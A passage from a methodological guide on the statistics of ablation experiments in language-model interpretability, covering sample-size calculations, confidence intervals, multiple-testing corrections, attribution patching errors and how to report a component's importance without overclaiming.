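The number of prompts an experiment needs depends on the smallest effect worth detecting and on how much the effect varies from prompt to prompt. An experimenter with a rough idea of both can calculate the number before running anything.

### The same prompts with and without the component

In a paired design, the intact and ablated models answer the same prompts, and the experimenter subtracts one score from the other on each prompt. A prompt that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so the subtraction removes most of the variation in scores caused by prompt difficulty.

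With right-or-wrong scores, the effect on a prompt is 1 if the ablation turns a right answer wrong, −1 if it turns a wrong answer right, and 0 otherwise. Let $d$ be the share of prompts whose outcome changes in either direction. The squared effect is 1 on those prompts and 0 on all others, so its average is $d$, and the variance of the per-prompt effect is

$$\sigma^2 = d - \Delta^2.$$

Suppose that ablating a head lowers accuracy from 60% to 55% and changes the outcome on 15% of prompts. Then 10% of prompts go from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. The variance is 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475, and the standard deviation is 0.384. With 100 prompts, the 95% interval extends

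$$1.96 \times \frac{0.384}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.075$$

to either side of the estimate, or 7.5 points. Even if the estimate came out at exactly 5 points, the interval would run from −2.5 to 12.5 and include zero.

The power of an experiment is the chance that it detects a true effect of a given size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models, and it applies equally to a model and its ablated copy. For a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, the number of prompts is

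$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.1475}{0.05^2} \approx 460.$$

The 1.96 sets the cutoff for calling an effect real. The 0.84 puts the true effect far enough above that cutoff for 80% of estimates to exceed it.

If the intact and ablated models answered different prompts, the two variances would add up to 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.4875, and the same formula would give about 1,530 prompts per condition, or 3,060 in all. An experimenter who uses the same prompts for both models but treats the two accuracies as independent gets an interval 1.8 times too wide.

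*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, can make this mistake easy because it calculates sample sizes with a formula for two separate proportions, which would give roughly the unpaired number. Its simulation option suits an ablation better because the user can specify how strongly the two models' results are linked.

The required number changes quickly with the size of the effect and with $d$:

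| True effect | $d = 0.10$ | $d = 0.15$ | $d = 0.30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,950 | 2,940 | 5,880 |
| 5 points | 310 | 460 | 930 |
| 10 points | 70 | 110 | 230 |

A small pilot gives a first estimate of $d$, which will be high if many prompts have nearly tied answers, even if the component has little effect.

### Scores that need fewer prompts

Scoring the probability of the right answer usually gives more precise results than scoring answers as right or wrong. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions where that probability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, sampling one answer per question gives a score with a variance of 1/4, while using the probability itself gives 1/12. Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling, but it also rounds every probability to 0 or 1, so the variance is again 1/4. It can also shift the average. For example, if the probabilities are spread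 evenly between 1/3 and 1, greedy decoding raises the average score from 2/3 to 3/4. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

A log-probability score can need few prompts. In Huang's copying experiment, the reported interval implies that the effect had a standard deviation of about 0.31 nats across prompts. About 75 prompts would then be enough to detect an effect of 0.1 nats, which lowers the probability of the right word by about a tenth.

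When the model has to write out its reasoning, the experimenter can't read the answer's probability from a single step. Sampling several answers per prompt helps until most of the remaining error comes from variation between prompts. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, taking ten samples per question from each model instead of one lowers the smallest difference the experiment can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited samples would lower it only to 6.6.

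### Choosing the interval

The bootstrap that Huang used is a good default for differences in log-probability, with each prompt's intact and ablated scores kept together when resampling. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many prompts, because the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives nearly the same interval. The bootstrap is more useful for statistics without a simple formula for the standard error, such as a median or a ratio of two effects.

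The usual 95% interval, which is based on the bell curve, and the bootstrap interval are both unreliable for right-or-wrong scores on few prompts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the usual interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

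For a single proportion, such as the ablated model's accuracy or the share of answers that changed, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. If $\hat{p}$ is the observed share and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 19 right answers out of 20, the bell-curve interval runs from 85% to 105%, even though accuracy can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 76% to 99%. For 20 out of 20, the bell-curve interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, as if the result were certain.

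The Wilson interval also shows how rough a pilot estimate is. If 15 of 100 pilot answers change, $d$ could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%, so detecting a 5-point effect could take anywhere from about 280 to 720 prompts.

An exact interval, calculated directly from the binomial distribution, is the cautious choice for very small counts or for shares near 0% or 100%, though Bowyer and colleagues find it wider than necessary in practice. A Bayesian interval combines the counts with a starting assumption about the share. If that assumption treats every value as equally plausible, then after $k$ successes in $n$ trials the share follows a Beta distribution with parameters $1+k$ and $1+n-k$. The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

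The Wilson interval doesn't apply directly to a difference between two accuracies on the same prompts. When few answers change, an exact test on the changed answers is safer. Suppose 10 of 100 answers go from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. If the ablation had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 10 to 5 would then occur 30% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the ablation lowers accuracy.

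### Prompts that share a template

Prompts built from the same template tend to give similar effects, so they carry less information than the same number of independent prompts. The standard error has to treat each template as a unit, or cluster. Writing $\hat{\Delta}_i$ for the effect measured on prompt $i$, the formula for paired differences is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{templates } c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}\big(\hat{\Delta}_i - \hat{\Delta}\big)\Big)^2}.$$

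If the prompts in a template all deviate from the average in the same direction, their deviations add up before squaring and the standard error grows. Miller compared standard errors with and without this adjustment for grouping on three public tests. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the standard error was 1.34 points with the adjustment and 0.44 without it. On RACE-H, another reading test, the two were almost the same.

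If prompts come in equal clusters of $b$ and effects in the same cluster have a correlation of $r$, the required number of prompts grows by a factor of $1 + (b-1)r$. At 20 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the 460 prompts in the first example become about 1,340, spread over 67 templates. Writing more prompts for the same few templates soon stops helping. With ten templates, however many prompts each has, the standard error in that example can't fall below 3.8 points, which is what 100 independent prompts would give.

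The bootstrap needs the same adjustment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tests for changes in how a model tends to behave, using several paraphrases of each question. It resamples whole questions rather than single paraphrases, because paraphrases of one question aren't independent. It also cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

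Clustered formulas are reliable only with many clusters as well as many prompts. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, clustered intervals also contained the true value less often than stated when samples were small. An experimenter with only four or five templates should report the effect for each one and be cautious about any interval meant to apply to templates in general.

### Intervals over training runs

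For a claim about a way of training models, each trained model supplies one number, its average effect. With so few numbers, the estimated standard deviation is itself unreliable, and the interval has to be wider to allow for that. The $t$ distribution supplies the correction. If $s$ is the standard deviation across $m$ runs, the 95% interval extends

$$t_{m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

to either side of the average, where $t_{m-1}$ is 4.30 for three runs and 2.78 for five. This comes to 2.5 standard deviations for three runs, 1.2 for five and 0.7 for ten. With three runs, the average effect must therefore be more than 2.5 times as large as the spread between models before the interval excludes zero.

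Reaching 80% power takes five runs if the true effect is twice the standard deviation between runs, and ten if it equals the standard deviation. These figures assume that the effects roughly follow a bell curve across runs, which three or five models are too few to check.

When the component comes from a trained tool, that tool needs retraining too. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five sparse autoencoders from different seeds in each of three image-model settings. Li removed a feature found by one autoencoder, separately removed the most similar feature found by another, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. The second removal nearly reproduced the effect of the first in 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the setting. Each setting's 2,560 pairs came from only five autoencoders, so they are far from independent, and a standard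 error that treated them as independent would be much too small.

### Testing many heads at once

Testing 1,024 heads with a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 51 false alarms on average if none of the heads has an effect. The Bonferroni correction, which Shi and colleagues applied to edges, requires a p-value below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, for each head. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm in the whole experiment to at most 5%.

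The cutoff then rises from 1.96 standard errors to 4.06. For the 5-point effect with $d = 0.15$, the number of prompts becomes

$$n = \frac{(4.06 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.1475}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}420.$$

This is about three times the number of prompts needed to test a single head, although there are 1,024 times as many tests. With the original 460 prompts, the corrected test would detect such a head about 10% of the time.

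Another approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the heads that the experimenter reports. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

where $q$ is the acceptable share, often 5%. It then accepts the first $k$ results. For five tests with p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.60, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure accepts the first three. Bonferroni compares all five with 0.01 and accepts only the first.

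Suppose 25 of the 1,024 heads have a true effect of 5 points. Detecting 80% of them takes about 1,000 prompts with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, compared with 1,420 under Bonferroni. But about one in twenty of the reported heads may be false positives, which is reasonable for a list that someone will test further. If a paper's main claim depends on one head, it is better to use Bonferroni or Holm's method, which gives the same guarantee. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/$m$, the next with 0.05/($m-1$) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

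Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, applied all three corrections to the same data. They trained language models with 19 changes to the standard design and compared average accuracy on 12 tests with an unmodified baseline. The same seven changes made a significant difference under Bonferroni and Holm, and eleven did under Benjamini-Hochberg.

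A correction for multiple tests is valid only if the original p-values are right. These depend on a standard deviation estimated from three baseline runs, but Zhao and colleagues treated that estimate as exact. A comparison of one new run with the average of those three should use a $t$ distribution, which raises the uncorrected cutoff from 1.96 to 5.0 standard deviations and the Bonferroni cutoff to about 22. Only three of the seven differences reach the Bonferroni cutoff, and all three are losses of accuracy. Softpick, the change with the largest gain, was 4.5 standard deviations above the baseline, which is below even the uncorrected cutoff. Zhao and colleagues also trained Softpick three times, which gave a p-value of 0.0053, but correcting for 19 tests raises it to 0.10. Pooling the seeds from every configuration they retrained would lower these cutoffs, but the losses would still be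 better established than the gains.

Any correction for multiple comparisons has to include every head the experimenter tested, even those left out of the report. *evalci* follows this rule by correcting across all comparisons.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure's guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation, but heads tested on the same prompts may not meet that condition. An alternative method accounts for the correlations between heads. The experimenter picks about half the prompts at random, reverses the sign of every head's effect on those prompts, and records the largest average effect of any head, measured in standard errors. After several thousand repetitions, the cutoff for all heads is the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed. This method requires no new model runs, and its cutoff is often lower than the Bonferroni cutoff, but it assumes that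 gains and losses are equally likely when a head has no effect.

### Supporting a claim of no effect

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that a component has no effect. In the first example, an estimate of zero from 100 prompts would have an interval of about ±7.6 points, so a true effect of 5 points would still be quite plausible.

Before seeing the results, the experimenter sets a margin equal to the smallest effect that would matter. A claim of no effect holds if the whole confidence interval lies between minus and plus that margin. This is called an equivalence test, and Kousar and Zia used one with a margin of 0.10 points in their study of MambaVision. A 90% interval is enough because each end serves as a one-sided test with a 5% error rate.

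If the true effect is zero, the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of success with a margin of $\delta$ is

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.28)^2\,d}{\delta^2}.$$

With $d = 0.15$, a margin of 5 points requires about 510 prompts, and a margin of 2 points requires about 3,210. Measuring a component that rarely changes an answer takes fewer prompts, and with $d = 0.02$, about 430 are enough for the 2-point margin.

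The margin has to depend on the experiment's purpose. Someone pruning a head might accept a loss of 1 point, while someone testing whether a head belongs to a circuit might regard 1 point as important. If the experimenter chooses the margin after seeing the interval, almost any result can pass. Li fixed the tolerance for "nearly reproduced" before measuring the three settings and marked every analysis added later.

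If no answer changes at all, the bell-curve formula gives a standard error of zero and is useless. An exact calculation still works. If the true change rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no change in 20 independent prompts is $(1-r)^{20}$. This chance falls to 5% when

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} = 0.139,$$

so a change rate of up to about 14% remains possible. The effect on accuracy can't be larger than the change rate, so it could still be as much as 14 points. To bring the limit down to 5%, the experimenter needs 59 prompts without a single change, and for 1% the number is 299. Any observed change raises these numbers.

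A null result can also come from a broken experiment. *A Calibrated Instrument* guards against this with two checks adapted from Kaplan (2026). The first compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, to make sure the test doesn't find false effects. The second includes cases with a known effect, which the test should detect. In an ablation study, the second check could be to remove an attention head that earlier experiments have shown to matter. If that also changes nothing, the ablation hook probably doesn't work.

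### A cheap screen followed by exact ablation

Ablating each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B on 1,420 prompts takes about 1.45 million ablated runs. A two-stage experiment needs far fewer, because it screens every head with a method that needs little compute, then ablates only a shortlist exactly. Using fresh prompts for the second stage also helps keep the reported effects from being inflated by selection, a bias known as the winner's curse.

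Suppose the shortlist has 50 heads. The Bonferroni correction then covers only 50 tests, so the cutoff is 3.29 standard errors and the second stage needs about 1,010 prompts. That makes 50,500 ablated runs, about 29 times fewer than testing every head would take. The smaller correction is valid only because the second stage uses different prompts from the ones used to select the heads.

Exact ablation on a small set of prompts can serve as a screen, but the set can easily be too small. Suppose one head has a true effect of 5 points, the others have none, and $d$ is 0.15 for all of them. With 100 screening prompts, the head has only a 36% chance of making the top 50, because many heads with no effect will have larger estimates by luck. With 400 prompts the chance is 83%, but the screen then takes about 410,000 runs. A log-probability score would usually do better on the same prompts.

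Attribution patching is much cheaper. It applies the gradient estimate from edge attribution patching to whole heads, and one backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all of them. For a score $M$, a head's output $a$ and its replacement $a'$, the estimate is

$$M(a') - M(a) \approx \nabla M(a) \cdot (a' - a).$$

The method needs a score that changes smoothly, such as log-probability or logit difference. Greedy accuracy won't work, because a tiny change in a head's output almost never changes which answer the model ranks highest. An experimenter who cares about accuracy can still screen the heads by log-probability and then measure accuracy in the second stage.

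### Where attribution patching goes wrong

Attribution patching assumes that the score changes linearly as an output moves from its original value to its replacement. Suppose a head's output is a single number $a$, the score is $-(1-a)^2$, and $a = 1$ in the intact model. The slope at that point is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, but setting $a$ to zero lowers the score by 1.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to this kind of curvature. With $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the score, the error is

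$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \text{a smaller remainder}.$$

In the example, the second derivative is −2 and $\delta$ is −1, so the correction is −1, exactly the missing amount. In a real model, computing the correction takes one more backward pass. The curvature comes mostly from the layers after the component. Zhang and Wang found that it was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. Looking at a component alone therefore doesn't show whether its estimate is reliable.

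In GPT-2 small, for example, head 11 of layer 4 detects repeated names. On the "Mary and John" task, it had the seventh-largest true effect of the 144 heads, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a shortlist of the top 20 heads would have left it out. The curvature correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

Overall, attribution patching did well on this task. Its top 20 contained 19 of the true top 20. It was much less accurate elsewhere:

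| Model and task | Heads compared | Share of the true top heads found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, later year | Top 5 | 70% |
| GPT-2 small, later year | Top 20 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | Top 5 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | Top 10 | 40% |

These figures compare lists of equal length, so a longer shortlist should catch more of the top heads. An experimenter who wants to find the five most important heads can shortlist 50 and then rank them by exact ablation.

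To find unreliable estimates, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate. For head 11 of layer 4, this gives (0.404 − 0.174)/0.174, or 1.32, well above their suggested cutoff of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, that cutoff flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. In another test on the same model it flagged only 7% of components, so the amount of work needed to check every flagged component is hard to predict.

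The correction can fail when the replacement is far from the original output. On the "Mary and John" task in Pythia-410M, a single correction raised the average error on the five most important heads from 22% to 47% of the range of true effects. Splitting the change into five steps lowered the error to 18%. On factual prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, five steps reduced the error only from 53% to 49%.

Using more prompts doesn't average out the errors, because they often go in the same direction. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, tried to learn these errors from a small number of exact measurements. On factual prompts, correcting each head's average estimate by its average error on earlier prompts cut the error in that estimate by 75% to 79%. On "Mary and John" prompts, the same method increased the error in the average estimates for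 Qwen2.5-7B by 52%. They had taken the exact measurements mostly where the estimated effects were large, and those cases were probably not typical of the rest.

A second experiment supports that explanation. On single prompts, Zhang and colleagues exactly measured the importance of 256 of the 14,336 neurons in an MLP block of Gemma-2-9B, then used the median error of the estimates to correct those for the other neurons. Estimating the median from a sample spread evenly over large and small estimates reduced the total error by 17% to 26%, compared with measuring the 256 neurons with the largest estimates and leaving the rest uncorrected. When they used only the largest estimates to find the median, the error nearly doubled on two of three tasks.

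For choosing a shortlist, though, simply measuring the components with the largest estimates worked well. Both this method and the corrected one found almost all of the ten largest effects on each prompt. The correction is more useful to someone who needs accurate values for every component.

An experimenter can check for missed heads by ablating a random sample from outside the shortlist. If none of 59 sampled heads has a large effect, the experimenter can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the unlisted heads have one. In a model with 1,024 heads, that could still leave nearly 50 missed heads. The check can show that the screen failed badly, but ruling out even one missed head requires testing every head. Neither stage will find heads that matter only when another head is missing.

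### Approximate numbers for common claims

The numbers below are for right-or-wrong scores, a 5-point effect, $d = 0.15$, independent prompts, a 5% error rate and 80% power, unless the last column lists different assumptions. They will change if a pilot gives a different $d$.

| Claim | Unit to replicate | Approximate number | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head, named in advance, affects accuracy | Prompts | 460 | Same prompts for both models |
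| The same, with prompts built from templates | Templates | 67, with 20 prompts each | Correlation of 0.1 within a template |
| One head affects log-probability by 0.1 nats | Prompts | 75 | Standard deviation of 0.31 nats |
| A head found by testing all 1,024 affects accuracy | Prompts | 1,420 | Bonferroni correction |
| A head from a shortlist of 50 affects accuracy | Fresh prompts | 1,010 | Bonferroni correction, other prompts used for the screen |
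| A head's effect is smaller than 5 points either way | Prompts | 510 | True effect of zero, margin fixed in advance |
| An ablation changes fewer than 5% of answers | Prompts | 59 | No answer changes |
| A head matters more than random heads | Control draws | 19 | The head beats every control |
| A way of training produces the effect | Trained models | 5 to 10 | Effect one to two times the standard deviation between runs |

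## How should the importance of a component be reported?

A report on an ablation should claim no more than the experiment tested and give readers enough detail to check the claim. Missing detail causes problems even in peer-reviewed work. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

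### Five levels of claim

Huang ranks claims about a component in five levels of strength, from correlation to mechanistic role. The table applies these levels to a head that might matter for addition.

| Claim | What it means | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The head behaves differently when the model adds | Recorded outputs or attention weights on addition and other prompts |
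| Decodability | The head's output contains information about whether the prompt asks for addition | A simple classifier that reads this from the output on new prompts, and does better than one trained on shuffled labels |
| Intervention effect | Changing the head's output changes the score | Ablation on held-out prompts, with a larger effect than matched controls have |
| Task-specific causal contribution | Removing the head harms addition more than other tasks | The same ablation on other tasks that the model can do, with a larger difference than control heads show |
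| Mechanistic role | The head does a stated job, such as passing on which operation the prompt requests | Interventions whose results follow from that job, on new kinds of prompt, with controls for other explanations |

A claim in the table can hold even when the weaker claims above it do not. For example, a head may have a large intervention effect even though no simple classifier can extract any information from its output. Huang claims only an intervention effect for the five copying heads in GPT-2 small, because the test for task-specificity failed.

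A mechanistic role also has to hold outside the prompts that suggested it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) rechecked a head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token head". On 150 samples of varied text, the head attended most to the previous token in 42% of cases. That is probably far above chance, but the label is wrong for most of the samples.

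Authors often claim more than their methods can support. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, used a three-level scale to compare the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of cases, the wording implied a higher level than the method could support. Their codebook treats "is responsible for" as a claim about mechanism, which an ablation alone doesn't establish.

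The figure is rough because a language model did most of the coding. When seven models repeated the coding with fixed instructions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. The study also measured only wording, so it doesn't show that half of the findings are wrong. The paper is also inconsistent about "encodes", which its codebook puts at the highest level but its closing checklist counts as a claim of association. Stating what the experimenter changed and what happened to the score is safer than relying on a verb.

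### A head with a large effect but no confirmed role

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asked whether several weaker kinds of evidence together establish a role. The study used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. It covered arithmetic, number comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with factual questions as a control. Each kind had 25 questions. There were four tests:

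- **Necessity.** Quirke zeroed heads at every token position and looked for groups of up to five that damaged one kind of question more than any other. This worked cleanly in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and question type.
- **Decodability.** A simple classifier tried to tell from the chosen heads' outputs which kind of question the model was answering. It was right 76% to 93% of the time.
- **Repair.** After zeroing a head, Quirke put its original output back, either only at the prompt's tokens or only at the answer's, and measured how much of the damage this undid.
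- **Transfer.** Quirke took a head's output from a prompt that asks for one operation, such as adding hours to a time, and inserted it into a matching prompt that asks for the opposite one. If the output carries the operation, the model should move towards the first prompt's answer.

The clearest case comes from Qwen on clock times, where the highest-ranked head was head 0 of layer 0.

| Test | Result | Comparison |
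|---|---|---|
| Necessity, five heads together | Log-probability of the right answer falls by 1.875 nats | Falls by at most 0.486 nats on other kinds of question |
| Repair, head 0 of layer 0 | 82% of the damage undone from the prompt's tokens | 6% undone from the answer's tokens |
| Transfer, head 0 of layer 0 | Log-probability of the first prompt's answer rises by 1.209 nats | Rises by 1.338 nats in the control |

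In the transfer control, both prompts asked for the same operation, so inserting the head's output could not have switched the operation. The score still rose slightly more than in the real test, and the scores of other candidate answers rose too, including impossible ones. The head's output therefore carried broad information about the first prompt, but the experiment provides no evidence that it carried the operation.

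Across the three models, Quirke highlights eight heads or groups whose damage could be repaired from the prompt's tokens. All eight failed the transfer test. Some had almost no effect on the second prompt, some moved the answer the wrong way, and others had no more effect than the controls. Decodability was also weak evidence, because randomly chosen heads from the same layers were at least as easy to decode by the study's measures.

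Another Qwen head, head 12 of layer 23, did not qualify as making a task-specific contribution. It looked specific to arithmetic by log-probability, which ablation lowered by 0.258 nats on arithmetic and by no more than 0.088 on other questions. But when Quirke counted how many greedy answers changed from right to wrong, the rate was 9.2% on 120 arithmetic prompts and reached 10.0% on the control questions, mostly those about times.

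Some of these heads may carry an operation even though the transfers failed. Quirke reports most of the head results without intervals. To check that the method could work, Quirke inserted a known task signal into Qwen prompts that left the task open, and the success rate rose from 26.7% to 80.0%. But the signal had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, and the transfer test requires overriding such a request. An override did work in a small model trained for the purpose, but only for one of three training seeds. Transfer also tests for only one possible role, and a head might instead help keep track of the prompt's context. Quirke concludes only that the four kinds of evidence don't always agree.

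### What to include

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact intervention, hook point and token positions | A hook in the wrong place removes a mixture of all the heads |
| Replacement value and the prompts it came from | Zeros, means and outputs from other prompts can give very different effects |
| Prompt population | The effect is an average over these prompts and may not hold for other wordings |
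| Score and decoding method | A head can look task-specific by log-probability and not by greedy accuracy |
| Selection rule and number of candidates | The largest of 1,024 estimates looks impressive even if no head matters |
| Held-out effect, its interval and the unit of replication | An interval over prompts doesn't cover new templates or retrained models |
| Control distribution, with the type and number of draws | One random control may be unusually harmful or harmless |
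| Effects on other tasks | A similar drop everywhere suggests general damage |
| Joint ablations tried | Single ablations miss components that can replace one another |
| Failed and excluded runs | One success means less after several unreported failures |

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, would add a numbered list of assumptions, each with an explanation of why it is plausible and either a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of the finding that would count against it. In an ablation study, the assumptions might be that the replacement value does no harm of its own and that no other component makes up for the missing one.

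Lin and Liu looked for a dedicated section on such assumptions in 30 papers and found none. However, the coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic details, so the count is weak evidence about the full texts. An audit of the main text of ten papers also found no such section, although six of them discussed some assumptions.

Authors should report excluded runs separately from null results. In one of Quirke's experiments, a Llama run failed its validity checks before the intervention began, so Quirke counts it neither for nor against the claim. This is fair only if the experimenter sets the checks in advance, because otherwise they could declare any unwelcome result invalid. Huang reported the rerun that weakened the case for task-specificity and also published a file that links every number in the paper to a saved result.

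### Rewriting an overclaim

Suppose a draft contains this sentence:

> Head 14.3 is responsible for arithmetic; removing it costs 12 points.

"Responsible" implies a mechanistic role, and "arithmetic" covers far more than any one set of prompts. The sentence also leaves out where the 12 points came from and how uncertain they are. An adequate report could read as follows (the model and all the numbers are invented).

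> Mean ablation of head 3 in layer 14 of Model M lowers greedy accuracy on two-digit addition from 71.0% to 62.0%, a drop of 9.0 points (95% interval 6.8 to 11.2, over 1,000 independent held-out prompts and one trained model). The hook replaces the head's output, at the input of the output projection and at every token position, with its average over 2,000 other addition prompts. On 400 discovery prompts, ablating this head caused the largest drop of all 1,024 heads, at 12 points. On the held-out prompts, ablating any one of the other 31 heads in the layer lowers accuracy by at most 3.4 points. Ablating this head also lowers accuracy on 1,000 clock-time questions by 7.0 points (5.0 to 9.0). The difference between the tasks is 2.0 points (−1.0 to 5.0), so the effect may not be specific to addition. Ablating the five highest-ranked heads together lowers addition accuracy by 21.0 points (18.2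 to 23.8), while their separate effects sum to 16.5. One run is excluded because it failed the hook test before scoring.

The reported drop in accuracy falls from 12 points to 9 because the 12 was measured on the prompts used to select the head. An abstract needs only one sentence: "Removing head 14.3 lowered Model M's accuracy on two-digit addition by 9 points (95% interval 7 to 11), with similar damage on clock-time questions."

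To claim a task-specific contribution, the author would need a clearer difference between the tasks and evidence that control heads don't produce it too. Claiming a role would require stating what the head passes on, then testing a prediction that follows from that.

### Rewriting a null result

A draft might also say:

> Head 9.6 plays no role in arithmetic.

With invented numbers again, a better version would be:

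> Mean ablation of head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6) in Model M lowers greedy accuracy on the same 1,000 addition prompts by 0.3 points (90% interval −0.6 to 1.2). We chose this head in advance, and the interval lies within the margin of ±2 points that we set before the experiment. Seventeen answers change from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. With the same code, removing head 14.3 lowers accuracy by 9.0 points, so the experiment can detect an effect of that size. Removing head 9.6 together with the two later heads whose direct effects rose most after its ablation lowers accuracy by 0.8 points (−0.3 to 1.9). We have not tested other combinations.

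This is evidence that the model can do these sums without the head's prompt-specific information, but not that the head does nothing in the intact model.

Quirke reports a null result with an upper bound on the effect. To try to make Qwen switch between addition and subtraction in sums of the form (a ± b) × c, Quirke found a direction in the residual stream that separated the two operations and added it while the model was writing its answer. The model gave the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials from addition to subtraction and 0 of 32 from subtraction to addition. For each, the exact 95% interval extends to 10.9%, well below the 30% effect that Quirke had decided in advance to look for.

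This rules out a large effect for that direction at that layer, but not a small effect or a signal elsewhere in the model. Quirke also reports that the intervention barely changed the output in one of the two directions, so the result of zero in that case is weaker evidence.

### A minimum overlap of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues propose a minimum standard for calling a circuit stable. Researchers would resample the prompts at least 100 times, search for a circuit on each sample, and call the result stable only if the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits is above 0.8. Otherwise, they would warn readers that the circuit's structure may be unreliable. Méloux and colleagues call the threshold tentative, and the mean index in their own bootstrap tests was only 0.561.

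The threshold is stricter than it may sound. If two circuits of $n$ edges each share $s$ of them, the condition is

$$\frac{s}{2n-s} > 0.8, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s > \tfrac{8}{9}\,n.$$

Two circuits of 100 edges can therefore differ in 11 of them, but two circuits of nine edges have to be identical.

A circuit can be wrong even when its overlap with other circuits is high. When Méloux and colleagues varied the search method for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, three of the circuits had overlaps of 0.81 to 0.96 with the most typical one, yet all three disagreed with the full model on 73% to 75% of prompts. A search that makes the same mistake on every resample will easily pass the 0.8 test.

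Low overlap can also be harmless. Two circuits of five heads might differ only in which of two interchangeable heads the search kept. Their Jaccard index would be 4/6, or 0.67, although they may work equally well.

Haklay and colleagues propose a way to detect such pairs. They swap the weights that determine which tokens two heads attend to, separately swap the weights that determine what the heads output, and measure how much the model's output probabilities change. If both changes are small, the heads are interchangeable on the prompts tested. In five published circuits, heads that researchers had grouped by function were more interchangeable with one another than heads in random groups were, though the groups were not sharply separated. Swapping two useless heads would also change nothing, so the experimenter has to show that removing both harms the model's performance.

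Reports should give a circuit's overlap alongside its size and its rate of agreement with the full model. For a single head, the share of resamples that select it serves the same purpose.

### Cost and exploratory work

Most items in the list need no computing time, because the experimenter only has to write down what was done. In the invented example, the rest add roughly a tenth to the number of model runs. Screening 1,024 heads on 400 prompts takes about 410,000 runs, and measuring the chosen head, its controls, the second task and the joint ablation takes about 40,000 more.

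Real studies can also require only modest compute. Quirke estimates 60 to 80 hours on one high-end GPU for all the experiments on the three large models, and Huang's main experiment ran in minutes on a laptop. The objection is stronger when a large model writes long answers, because every control then needs a full set of generations. Most researchers can't retrain a large model several times.

An author who can't run a test can make a narrower claim, such as one about a single released model instead of a training procedure. In their checklist, Joshi and colleagues advise authors whose claim is stronger than their method to either improve the method or weaken the claim.

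Another objection is that early, exploratory work needs freedom more than confidence intervals. Lan and colleagues agree that a new field benefits from starting informally. They want guidelines to set only minimum requirements and warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. Lin and Liu acknowledge a similar risk, that authors will paste in standard paragraphs about assumptions without testing anything.

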